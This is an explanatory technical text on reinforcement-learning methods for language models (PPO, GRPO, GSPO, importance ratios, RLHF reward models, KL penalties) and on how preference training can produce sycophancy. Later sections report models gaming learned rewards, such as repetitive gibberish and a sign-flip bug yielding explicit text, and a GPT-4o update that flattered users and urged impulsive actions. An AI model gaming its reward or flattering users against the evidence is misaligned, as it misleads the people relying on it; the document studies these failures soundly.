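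Experiments with GRPO suggest that moderate random errors in the reward do limited harm. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 48.4% on six benchmarks with a clean reward, 47.8% when the checker wrongly rejected 10% of outputs, and 46.8% when it wrongly accepted 10%. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on programming tasks, and its average score stayed within one percentage point of the clean result with up to 20% noise. They add that their confidence intervals allow for larger losses.

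*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) disputes the reassuring results of some earlier experiments, arguing that many answers in their supposedly wrong answer keys were correct. When the keys really were wrong, it found that proposed remedies did no better than plain GRPO. Differences in the kind of error probably explain much of the disagreement. Random mistakes partly cancel out over many rollouts, but a wrong answer key rewards the same wrong answer every time, so the policy gradient makes that answer more likely, just as it would a correct one.

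## Spreading one reward over many tokens

A reward applies to a whole output, but a policy-gradient update changes the probabilities of individual tokens. Most training runs also reuse each rollout after the weights have changed. A developer therefore has to decide how much of the reward to credit to each token, and how to correct for the difference between the model that generated a rollout and the model being trained.

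Reuse saves time because generating a rollout takes much longer than computing its token probabilities afterwards. Developers generate a large batch of rollouts, split it into smaller batches and update the weights after each one. With eight small batches, the last update uses text from a model seven updates old. Researchers call rollouts from the current model on-policy and all others off-policy, or stale if an older version of the model generated them. In practice, even fresh rollouts are slightly off-policy, because the program that generates the text and the program that computes the gradients calculate slightly different probabilities from the same weights.

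### One action or many

Reinforcement learning, the field that the policy gradient comes from, describes training in terms of actions and rewards. A developer can treat the whole output as one action with one reward, or treat each token as an action that depends on the text so far. In the second case, every token gets zero reward except the last, which gets the reward for the whole output. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, show that both descriptions give the same expected reward. By the chain rule, they also give the same gradient if the rollouts are on-policy. The choice matters once a developer gives tokens separate advantages or trains on stale rollouts.

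### PPO and its value model

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017, treats each token as an action. It adds a value model, a second network that predicts the final reward from the text so far. In the simplest version, a token's advantage is how much that token changes the prediction.

In the cat example, where "on the mat" and "on the rug" earn a reward of 1, the expected reward is 0.24 before the first word. It rises to 0.48 after "on" and 0.60 after "on the". The table shows the advantages that a perfect value model would give.

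| Token | Prediction before | Prediction after | Change | Final reward minus prediction before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| the | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.52 |
| mat | 0.60 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

For the wrong answer "under the table", the prediction falls from 0.24 to 0 at "under" and stays there. "Under" gets an advantage of −0.24 and the other two words get 0, so the entire penalty goes to the word that caused the failure.

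PPO usually mixes the last two columns by a method called generalised advantage estimation. If δₜ is the change at token t, the advantage is

Aₜ = δₜ + λ δₜ₊₁ + λ² δₜ₊₂ + …

At λ = 0 this is the change alone, and at λ = 1 it is the final reward minus the prediction. A low λ reduces noise but passes on the value model's errors, while λ = 1 avoids those errors but leaves more noise (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026, *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*).

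PPO then maximises

Σₜ min( wₜ Aₜ , clip(wₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aₜ )

where wₜ is the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it, and "clip" moves a value outside the range to the nearest end. Suppose ε is 0.2 and the old model gave "on" a probability of 0.50. If "on" has a positive advantage, its term stops contributing to the update once the probability passes 0.60. If the advantage is negative, the term stops contributing below 0.40. There is no limit in the other direction. A token with a negative advantage whose probability has risen tenfold counts ten times as much.

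The value model is usually about as large as the language model, so it takes a lot of memory, and it has to score unfinished text. Its per-token estimates don't always help. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) trained agents to use files as memory and compared its default of one advantage per response with a separate advantage for each token, changing nothing else. The agents completed 54.4% of 512 test tasks with one advantage per response and 50.1% with per-token advantages. Per-token advantages did better on only one of the four kinds of task.

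### GRPO

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does without the value model. It samples a group of rollouts for each prompt and gives every token in a rollout the same advantage:

A = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

For rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each token of the correct rollout gets 1.73 and each token of a wrong one gets −0.58. GRPO keeps PPO's clipped token ratios, averages the terms within each rollout and then averages over the G rollouts in the group:

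(1/G) Σᵢ (1/lengthᵢ) Σₜ min( wᵢₜ Aᵢ , clip(wᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ )

Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to very easy and very hard prompts, as the comparison with MaxRL showed. This effect may be modest with small groups. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) simulated 6,000 prompts with eight rollouts each. Prompts with a success rate below 10% or above 90% received 17.0% of the total gradient with the division and 14.3% without it.

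GRPO thus treats the whole output as one action when it computes the advantage, but treats each token as a separate action when it corrects for stale rollouts. Researchers disagree about whether this is sound.

### Importance ratios

Importance sampling corrects an average when the samples come from the wrong distribution. Suppose the old model writes answer A half the time and answer B otherwise, while the new model would write A 60% of the time. Weighting each A by 1.2 and each B by 0.8 gives, on average, the same result as sampling from the new model. These weights are called importance ratios.

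A token's ratio is its probability under the new model divided by its probability under the old one, given the same preceding text. The ratio for the whole output is the product of the token ratios. Group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO), a 2025 variant of GRPO, instead uses the geometric mean of the token ratios, which is their product raised to the power 1/n, where n is the number of tokens in the output.

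The table compares the exact product with the GSPO ratio and with a first-order sum, 1 plus each token ratio's difference from 1.

| Token ratios | Exact product | First-order sum | GSPO ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens at 1.01 | 1.105 | 1.10 | 1.01 |
| 100 tokens at 1.01 | 2.70 | 2.00 | 1.01 |
| 1,000 tokens at 1.01 | about 21,000 | 11 | 1.01 |
| 500 tokens at 1.01 and 500 at 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

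A change of 1% per token is hardly noticeable, but over 1,000 tokens it can make the output 21,000 times as likely. An exact correction would then count this one rollout as 21,000 rollouts and outweigh the rest of the batch. The correction is right on average but far too noisy to use. *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization* (2026) notes that the product of the token ratios can still grow exponentially when the change per token shrinks with the square root of the length. For instance, halving the change to 0.5% while quadrupling the length to 4,000 tokens raises the product from 21,000 to about 460 million.

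Correcting each token separately avoids these extremes but leaves out part of the correction. Suppose the old model began its answer with "under" 30% of the time, the new model does so 15% of the time, and both give the same probabilities to "the" and "table" after it. The token ratios are 0.5, 1 and 1, so "under" gets half weight while "the" and "table" keep full weight, even though the new model would reach them only half as often. The exact ratio of 0.5 would apply to all three words.

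Han and Hu show that token ratios still give the correct gradient for a substitute objective. This objective measures how much better the new model's next token would be if the old model wrote everything before and after it. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) bounds the difference between this objective and the true expected reward. The bound grows with the average KL divergence per token and with the square of the sequence length.

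### The case for GSPO

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced GSPO for Alibaba's Qwen models in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*. They argue that GRPO misapplies importance sampling, which averages over many samples, because GRPO has only one sample from each next-token distribution. In their view, this adds noise that builds up over long outputs and eventually ruins the model. They propose applying the correction to the whole output, because the reward is also given for the whole output.

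One token from each prefix can be enough, because training averages over many prefixes just as it averages over many prompts. The argument about single samples is therefore weaker than it appears. A better reason to doubt token ratios is that they do not correct for the preceding text, but GSPO does not fully correct for it either. In the example with "under", GSPO gives all three words a ratio of 0.79, the cube root of 0.5.

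GSPO also clips whole rollouts instead of tokens. In the Qwen experiments, it dropped a good rollout from the update when its ratio rose above 1.0004 and a bad one when its ratio fell below 0.9997. GRPO's per-token limits were 1.27 and 0.8. GSPO would therefore discard a good 1,000-token rollout in which every token had a ratio of 1.01, while GRPO would use all of it. GSPO's limits correspond to exact ratios of 1.49 and 0.74 for 1,000 tokens and 55 and 0.05 for 10,000 tokens, so they are much looser for long outputs.

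The experiments used Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, or experts. After a single update, about 10% of the experts the model chose for the same rollout changed, which made the token ratios jump. GRPO trained properly only with Routing Replay, which makes the model reuse its earlier choice of experts. GSPO didn't need it and got better results with the same amount of computation, even though the share of tokens it clipped was about a hundred times GRPO's.

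### Token ratios as a first-order approximation

Later in 2025 the Qwen team gave a justification for the token objective it had criticised. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, write each token ratio as 1 + δ, where δ is small, and approximate the exact ratio for a T-token output as

(1 + δ₁)(1 + δ₂) … (1 + δ_T) ≈ 1 + δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_T

The right-hand side leaves out products such as δ₁δ₂. Its gradient is the sum of the tokens' log-probability gradients, each weighted by that token's ratio. Multiplied by the reward, this is exactly the policy gradient with token ratios. When the old and new models are identical, every δ is zero and the two objectives have the same gradient. When the models are close, following the token objective should still raise the expected reward.

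The approximation is accurate only when the changes are small over the whole output, not just at each token. With 1,000 tokens at 1.01, the δ terms add up to 10, which gives the 11 in the table. But the approximation leaves out the products of pairs of δ terms. There are 499,500 pairs, each contributing 0.0001, so together they add about 50, five times as much as the terms the approximation keeps. At 1.0001 per token, the exact ratio is 1.105 and the approximation gives 1.1. The gradients also differ when the total change is large. At 1.01, the exact correction gives each token's gradient a weight of about 21,000, while the token objective gives it 1.01.

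The token ratios deviate from 1 because of staleness and because the program that generates text differs numerically from the program that trains the model. In the December paper, Zheng and colleagues test whether reducing or correcting these deviations makes training more stable. They trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on 4,096 mathematics problems with a right-or-wrong reward, and made the test harder by generating text at lower numerical precision than they used for training.

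With on-policy rollouts, the best and most stable method was REINFORCE using the group's mean reward as its baseline and token ratios to correct for the numerical difference. Without the ratios, training soon collapsed and the model's entropy fell sharply. Dividing each rollout's loss by its length kept training stable but lowered test scores. Routing Replay did not help here, probably because it forces the model to use experts it would not otherwise choose.

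The next runs made two, four or eight updates per batch. Training now needed both token clipping and Routing Replay, and at two and four updates it collapsed early if either was missing. Replaying the training program's choice of experts worked better at two updates, and replaying the generating program's choice worked better at four and eight. Stable on-policy and off-policy runs reached similar peak scores.

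These results support the practical advice more strongly than they support the derivation. Clipping and Routing Replay keep the models close enough for the approximation to hold, but both bias the gradient, so the theory alone could not predict that they would help overall. The experiments don't include GSPO, so they don't show whether token ratios work as well as sequence ratios.

A baseline normally leaves the expected gradient unchanged, but Han and Hu show that the proof no longer applies once the ratios are clipped. With token ratios, a bias can remain even after GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward. They correct this by subtracting the average of the weighted gradient over all possible next tokens at each position. With sequence ratios, subtracting the group mean is enough.

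### Dividing by length

GRPO divides each rollout's loss by its length, which biases the model toward longer wrong answers and shorter correct ones. Suppose two wrong answers each have an advantage of −0.5, and one has 100 tokens while the other has 1,000. After the division, each token has a weight of −0.005 in the short answer and −0.0005 in the long one. With fresh rollouts, this is the same as making the long answer's penalty ten times smaller than the short one's. Correct answers have positive advantages, so the same division reinforces short ones more strongly.

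*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) identified this bias. Liu and colleagues argue that the division may account for part of the growth in answer length during the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from 2025. Many people took this growth as a sign that the model was learning to reason more carefully. Liu and colleagues also found the division in all five open-source PPO implementations they checked, although the PPO objective does not contain it.

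Dr. GRPO corrects this by dividing every rollout's loss by the same constant, such as the maximum permitted length, and omitting the division by the standard deviation. In tests on Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO's answers kept getting longer after the reward had nearly stopped improving. With Dr. GRPO, the length levelled off, and wrong answers on the test problems were much shorter, with no loss of accuracy. A developer can check for the problem by tracking the lengths of right and wrong answers separately, because the average length also rises when the model is learning something useful.

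Other work supports parts of this account. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports that a model trained on both correct and incorrect answers wrote longer outputs than one trained only on correct answers. The Qwen team's lower scores with length division are also consistent with it, although the team attributes them to the failure of the first-order approximation. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training only on correct answers with training only on incorrect ones and found the same performance trends with and without the correction, so the bias doesn't explain every difference between learning from correct and incorrect answers.

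CISPO, another variant, divides by the total number of tokens in the group. This gives tokens in long and short rollouts equal weight within a group, but tokens from prompts with long answers still get less weight. GSPO keeps the length division, because taking the geometric mean of the ratios puts a factor of 1/length into its gradient. A token in a long wrong answer therefore still gets a smaller penalty. With a constant divisor, longer rollouts tend to produce larger gradients and more noise, and Han and Hu note that the mean reward may be far from the best baseline when length and reward are correlated.

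### Comparing token and sequence corrections

The GSPO paper compared its own method with GRPO. Several papers from 2026 compare the two more independently, because they run both in the same set-up as baselines for something else.

*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) varied only the correction for staleness. It trained a model with about a billion parameters on school mathematics problems, making 32 updates per batch, with two runs per method. On-policy training reached 52.6% accuracy. GRPO's clipped token ratios and GSPO's clipped sequence ratios both matched it, with all four runs between 52.1% and 53.8%. Ignoring the staleness gave 48.1% and 49.1%, and token ratios without clipping gave 48.0% and 46.3%. At this scale, clipping the token ratios improved accuracy, and using sequence ratios instead made no clear difference.

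The next table adds results from two 2026 papers. *Stale but Stable* used problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), and *VESPO*, by Shen, Zhao and colleagues, averaged results over four sets of mathematics problems.

| Source | Model or test | Staleness | GRPO | GSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Stale but Stable* | AIME 2024 | lag of 1 | 31.3% | 32.3% |
| *Stale but Stable* | AIME 2024 | lag of 8 | 30.2% | 31.5% |
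| Shen and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B | 8 updates per batch | 26.8% | 26.7% |
| Shen and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 8 updates per batch | 54.6% | 56.4% |
| Shen and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 updates per batch | 57.0% | 59.1% |
| Shen and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 4 updates per batch | 54.0% | 59.9% |

GSPO usually scores higher, but mostly by only one or two points. The AIME set has 30 problems, so one point there is less than a third of a problem. The largest gap is on the mixture-of-experts model, where unstable routing disrupts token ratios the most.

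In *Token-Level Policy Optimization*, Lin, Wen and colleagues (2026) also found that GSPO beat GRPO, by less than a point on average, with Qwen models of 7 and 14 billion parameters. They made eight updates per batch. GPG, which uses no importance ratios, beat GRPO on both models and GSPO on the smaller one. Ignoring staleness may therefore be harmless over eight updates but harmful over 32, though the two tests also differ in models and tasks.

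These comparisons don't test the exact sequence ratio, because GSPO replaces it with a mean. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) makes this point and proposes giving each token the product of the ratios up to and including its own. This corrects for the text before a token and leaves out the noise from the text after it. In the example with "under", all three words would get the right ratio of 0.5. But if 1,000 tokens each had a ratio of 1.01, the last token would still get a ratio of 21,000.

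VESPO starts from the exact product W and shrinks extreme values smoothly. For good rollouts, it multiplies the gradient by W² e^(3(1 − W)), which is 1 when both models give the output the same probability, 0.2 when the output has become twice as likely, and practically zero when W is 21,000. VESPO averaged 28.3% on the Llama model, 60.9% on Qwen3-8B and 70.0% on the mixture-of-experts model. SAPO, which adjusts token ratios smoothly, also reached 60.9% on Qwen3-8B but only 51.7% on the mixture-of-experts model. Shen and colleagues developed VESPO and ran the competing methods with their published settings, so VESPO's 11-point lead over GSPO on the largest model needs independent confirmation.

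*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) reused rollouts until they were far out of date and found that the usual clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2 discarded much of what the model could still learn from them. Widening the range to between 0 and 5 restored fast early learning but let in updates that later destabilised training. The instability began at tokens in bad rollouts that the current model had already made much less likely, and the damaging updates came from the text after those tokens.

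## Learning a reward from human preference judgements

Many prompts have no answer key and no single text worth copying. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's judgements instead. Labellers compare outputs, a reward model learns to predict which they would prefer, and the policy gradient trains the language model to write outputs that the reward model scores highly. The reward model gives one score to a complete output, so RLHF uses a sequence-level loss with a learned score.

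Developers need the reward model because people can't judge every rollout. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used 2 million rollouts per training run but at most about 60,000 human judgements.

### Fitting the reward model

People find it easier to compare outputs than to score them. Ziegler and colleagues first asked labellers to rate outputs from 1 to 10, but good labellers used the scale differently from one another, and their ratings drifted as the model changed. For their experiments, the researchers instead showed each labeller four outputs and asked which was best.

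Developers usually build the reward model from a copy of the language model. They replace the last layer, which outputs token probabilities, with one that outputs a single number r. They then fit r using a formula for paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose the reward model gives output A a reward of 1.5 and output B a reward of 0.5. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that a labeller prefers A is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or 0.73. The loss is the negative logarithm of the predicted probability of the labeller's choice, which is 0.31 if the labeller picks A and 1.31 if the labeller picks B.

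If 73 out of 100 labellers pick output A over output B, the loss is lowest when A's reward is about 1 higher than B's. If 90 pick A, the difference that minimises the loss is about 2.2. The reward difference therefore measures how consistently people prefer an output, not how much better they find it. An answer that every labeller finds slightly better gets a larger reward advantage than one that 73% of them find far better. The loss depends only on differences between rewards, so adding 5 to every reward doesn't change it.

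Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, had labellers rank four to nine outputs per prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. When they shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, because each output appeared in up to eight pairs. They solved this by processing all the pairs from each prompt at once.

Their labellers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labellers who had supplied the training data, and 69.6% of those made by other labellers. A reward model thus predicted a labeller's choice about as well as another labeller would.

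### The KL penalty and its optimum

The last step trains the language model on its own rollouts, usually with PPO in the early work. The reward includes a KL penalty for moving away from the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before this step. If p is the trained model's distribution and p_ref the reference model's, training maximises

Σ p(u) [ r(u) − β log( p(u) / p_ref(u) ) ]

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm is the difference between the output's summed log-probabilities under the two models. Software can charge the penalty token by token or once for the whole output. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, note that the two are equivalent, because the expected token penalties add up to the KL divergence for the whole output.

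The best possible p has a simple formula. Define a distribution q by multiplying each reference probability by e^(r/β) and dividing by the total Z so that the results add up to 1:

q(u) = p_ref(u) e^(r(u)/β) / Z

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(u) = β log( q(u) / p_ref(u) ) + β log Z

Putting this into the objective cancels p_ref and leaves

β log Z − β Σ p(u) log( p(u) / q(u) )

The first term doesn't depend on the trained model. The sum in the second term is the KL divergence from p to q, which is never negative and is zero only when p equals q. The objective is therefore highest when the model's distribution is q.

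Suppose a prompt has only two possible outputs, with reference probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and rewards of 0 and 1. The first output keeps its weight of 0.9, because e⁰ is 1. The second gets a weight of 0.1 × e^(1/β).

| β | e^(1/β) | Weight of the second output | Its probability after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.65 | 0.165 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 0.272 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 7.39 | 0.739 | 0.45 |
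| 0.1 | 22,026 | 2,203 | over 0.999 |

At β = 0.5, the objective is 0.25 at the optimum and 0 if the model doesn't change. A model that always writes the second output has a reward of 1 and a penalty of 1.15, so its objective is −0.15. Without the penalty, always writing the second output would be best.

This is the same kind of objective as Huszár's, with q in place of the data's distribution. It therefore preserves variety, but only as much as q contains. Real training also stops short of the optimum. In a test with a known reward, Ziegler and colleagues found a significant gap from the optimum after 2 million rollouts, though further training largely closed it.

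### What the penalty can keep out

A reward model is reliable only for text like the outputs that labellers compared. Without the penalty, policy-gradient training can lead the language model to produce strange text that wrongly gets a high reward. When Ziegler and colleagues trained without the penalty, using a positive-sentiment classifier as the reward, the model wrote strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily" for unrelated prompts.

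The penalty for such text is large because the reference model almost never writes it. If the reference model produces some kind of output with probability s, a model that writes only that kind has a penalty of at least β log(1/s). Ziegler and colleagues used β = 0.1 for news summaries, with rewards scaled to a standard deviation of 1. At that setting, always writing one nonsense string whose summed log-probability under the reference model is −200 gives a penalty of 20, far more than the model is likely to gain in reward.

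The penalty is much smaller for fluent but bad text. Always writing the string of " a" that davinci-002 gave a log-probability of −23.5 would incur a penalty of 2.35, less than the 3.53 for always writing the ordinary story opening. The penalty would therefore offer limited protection if the reward model scored repetition highly. If the reference model agrees with a user's mistake 30% of the time, the penalty for always agreeing is only 0.12.

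The KL penalty measures how unusual an output is for the reference model, not how bad it is. It prevents most gibberish, but it can't correct a reward model that gives high scores to outputs with a common fault. Optimizing strongly for those scores can raise the predicted reward while the outputs get worse.

### The founding experiments

Ziegler and colleagues, at OpenAI, applied this procedure to a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters. In two tasks the model continued passages from books, either cheerfully or with vivid physical description. After training with about 5,000 comparisons, labellers preferred its continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description. They also preferred the cheerful model to one trained with a sentiment classifier as the reward 77% of the time.

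The other two tasks were summarising news articles and posts on the forum Reddit. Labellers preferred the summaries of a model trained with 60,000 labels to human-written ones 84% of the time for news and 96% for Reddit. The model had mostly learned to copy, taking 98% of its sentences for news and 71% for Reddit from the source. Using the first three sentences of the source as the summary did slightly better with the labellers than the model did.

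Copying produced accurate news summaries in 29 of 30 cases, compared with 19 of 30 for a model trained on human summaries. But accuracy doesn't explain why labellers preferred copies to good human summaries. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2* attributes this preference to a shortcut that let labellers work quickly: "if the summary copies, then select it." The reward model therefore learned from choices that didn't reflect what the researchers wanted.

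A more dramatic failure came from a coding error that reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. Reversing the reward alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but with both reversed, training favoured negative sentiment while keeping the output close to natural language. The researchers had told labellers to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon produced only such text, whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep and discovered this only after training had finished. They suggested giving labellers a way to stop a run.

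In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) returned to summarizing Reddit posts with larger models and better labels. They collected comparisons in large batches instead of continuously, which made label quality easier to control, and stayed in close contact with the labellers. Labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with each other.

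The final dataset had 64,832 comparisons. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large trained only on human summaries. The RLHF models wrote longer summaries, and length explained about a third of the difference between RLHF and supervised training at 6.7 billion parameters. After correcting for length, people still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model's summaries to the human ones about 65% of the time. They also preferred summaries from models trained on the learned reward to those from models trained on ROUGE.

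Ouyang and colleagues extended the method from one task to following instructions of many kinds. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked outputs, mostly for prompts customers had sent to OpenAI. About 57% of these prompts were for open-ended writing or brainstorming, so answer keys would have been of little use. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with example answers, trained a 6-billion-parameter reward model on rankings for 33,000 prompts, and ran PPO on 31,000 more.

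The resulting models are called InstructGPT. Labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter version to the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of the task. On tasks where everything in the answer should come from the prompt, InstructGPT invented information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Scores on some older language tests fell, but mixing the standard loss on ordinary text into the PPO updates reversed most of the drop.

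### What a preference judgement measures

A labeller compares two outputs and reports which they prefer. A reward model trained on these reports predicts what readers like the labellers would approve of, so accuracy affects the reward only when those readers notice it and care about it. Ouyang and colleagues say that their method aligns the model with the stated preferences of their labellers and researchers, not with human values in general. They prioritized helpfulness during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness in their final evaluations.

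The standard loss rewards a model for predicting what somebody wrote, whether or not readers would like it. RLHF, by contrast, can make a model more likely to open with a compliment, because people tend to approve of answers that do.

Training a model to predict text or to earn approval can make it agree with its users. A predictor agrees if agreement usually follows similar prompts in its training data, and changing the data may fix that. A model trained for approval may agree because agreement earned a higher reward, in which case the reward needs to change. The formula for q includes both influences: p_ref comes from prediction and e^(r/β) from approval. Lowering β gives approval more weight.

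A model is sycophantic when it affirms a user's views against the evidence or its better judgement. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes a separate bias that comes from the labeller's state when labelling, rather than from agreement between the answer and the user's beliefs.

### Preference signals in 2025 and 2026

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) describes a common training sequence of general pretraining, fine-tuning on example answers and preference training, sometimes followed by rewards for answers that a program can check. The open models OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 go through all four stages. Their preference stage uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

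Commercial developers can also collect judgements from users. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after its release.

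The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, says the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* adds that ChatGPT's memory feature made the effect stronger. Standard evaluations and small user tests had not revealed a problem. Some expert testers had been uneasy about the model's style, but no test specifically measured sycophancy. Because several changes were made together, the episode doesn't show how much the ratings alone contributed.

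A language model can also judge outputs. In Constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model compares outputs using written principles. Developers can give an AI judge a rubric, a list of criteria for scoring each rollout. A rubric makes the standard explicit, but it can reward agreement too.

In a study at Meta, *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge's written criteria can make a model sycophantic. They searched for 20 values, such as empathy and social harmony, that were likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers. They then trained Llama 3.2 3B by GRPO for 1,000 steps, using rubrics that either emphasised or suppressed selected values. Emphasising a value raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 2.95 percentage points compared with suppressing it. Randomly chosen values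 raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others, so written criteria don't generally cause sycophancy, but a badly worded one can.

### How much sycophancy comes from preferences

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) used a regression on human comparisons that Anthropic had published to estimate which features of an answer predicted the labeller's choice. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors. A reward model trained on human preferences also favoured truthful answers, other things being equal, so such a reward can encourage both truthfulness and agreement with the user.

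Bhattacharjee and colleagues used an AI grader to compare preferred and rejected answers in three newer sets of human judgements, separating appropriate from inappropriate agreement. The preferred answer was more often the more agreeable one, by a margin of 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in votes from the public site Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a set of judgements from five countries. Much of this preference appeared where the user was right. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but −2.3 in Community Alignment. The effect depends heavily on who judges and what they are asked to do.

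Even a weak preference can matter once training acts on it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the formula for q to show when this happens. Sort the reference model's answers to a mistaken user into those that agree and those that correct the mistake. At the optimum,

new odds of agreement = old odds × (average e^(r/β) of agreeing answers) / (average e^(r/β) of correcting answers)

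In the example with two outputs, suppose the second output agrees with the mistake. At β = 0.5, training raises the probability of agreement from 10% to 45%. If the reference model never agrees with the mistake, the odds of agreement are zero and remain zero after training.

The averages are of e^(r/β), not r, so a few very high rewards can decide the result. Suppose every correcting answer has a reward of 0.5, while 90% of agreeing answers have a reward of 0 and 10% have a reward of 2. Correcting answers then have the higher mean reward, 0.5 against 0.2. At β = 2, training lowers agreement from 10% to 9%, but at β = 0.5 it raises agreement to 21%, which comparing the mean rewards would not reveal.

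Shapira and colleagues also tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each question, they compared the rewards of 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing answers had the higher mean reward on about 30% to 40% of questions. They then sampled several answers from a model and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more samples made the results more sycophantic on the questions where agreeing answers had the higher mean reward, and less sycophantic on the others.

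Yang and colleagues question whether preference training is the main cause of sycophancy in practice. They used three tests to measure sycophancy after each training stage in three families of open models. The first test counts how often a model gives up a correct answer when challenged, and the second counts how often it sides with the user's stated opinion. The third, a social test, measures emotional validation, indirect advice and acceptance of the user's framing.

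| Test | Model | Pretrained | After example answers | After preferences | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenged answers | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| Challenged answers | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Challenged answers | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
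| Opinions | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Social | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| Social | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Social | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. On opinions and social sycophancy, most of the increase came earlier, from training on example answers. OLMo's largest later rise was on opinions, from 81.8% to 93.5%, and came after preference training, in a stage that rewarded checkable answers.

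These results don't refute the amplification argument. SmolLM3 used a relative of DPO, so none of the three families used the founding experiments' method, policy gradient against a separate model of human approval. Under the formula, sycophancy should also fall when the reward favours correction, which may explain some of the decreases. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that tests like the first one don't separate how strongly a user's claim moves the model from how firmly the model held its answer. It finds that later training changes the firmness far more.

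### Attempts to correct it

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a fixed amount λ from the reward of any answer that agrees with a user's mistake. The smallest λ that stops training from raising the rate of agreement is β times the logarithm of the ratio in the odds formula, or zero if training wouldn't raise the rate even without the penalty. In the two-output example this gives λ = 1, which cancels the reward for agreeing and returns the probability of agreeing to 10%. In the example with a few very high rewards, λ is 0.43 at β = 0.5.

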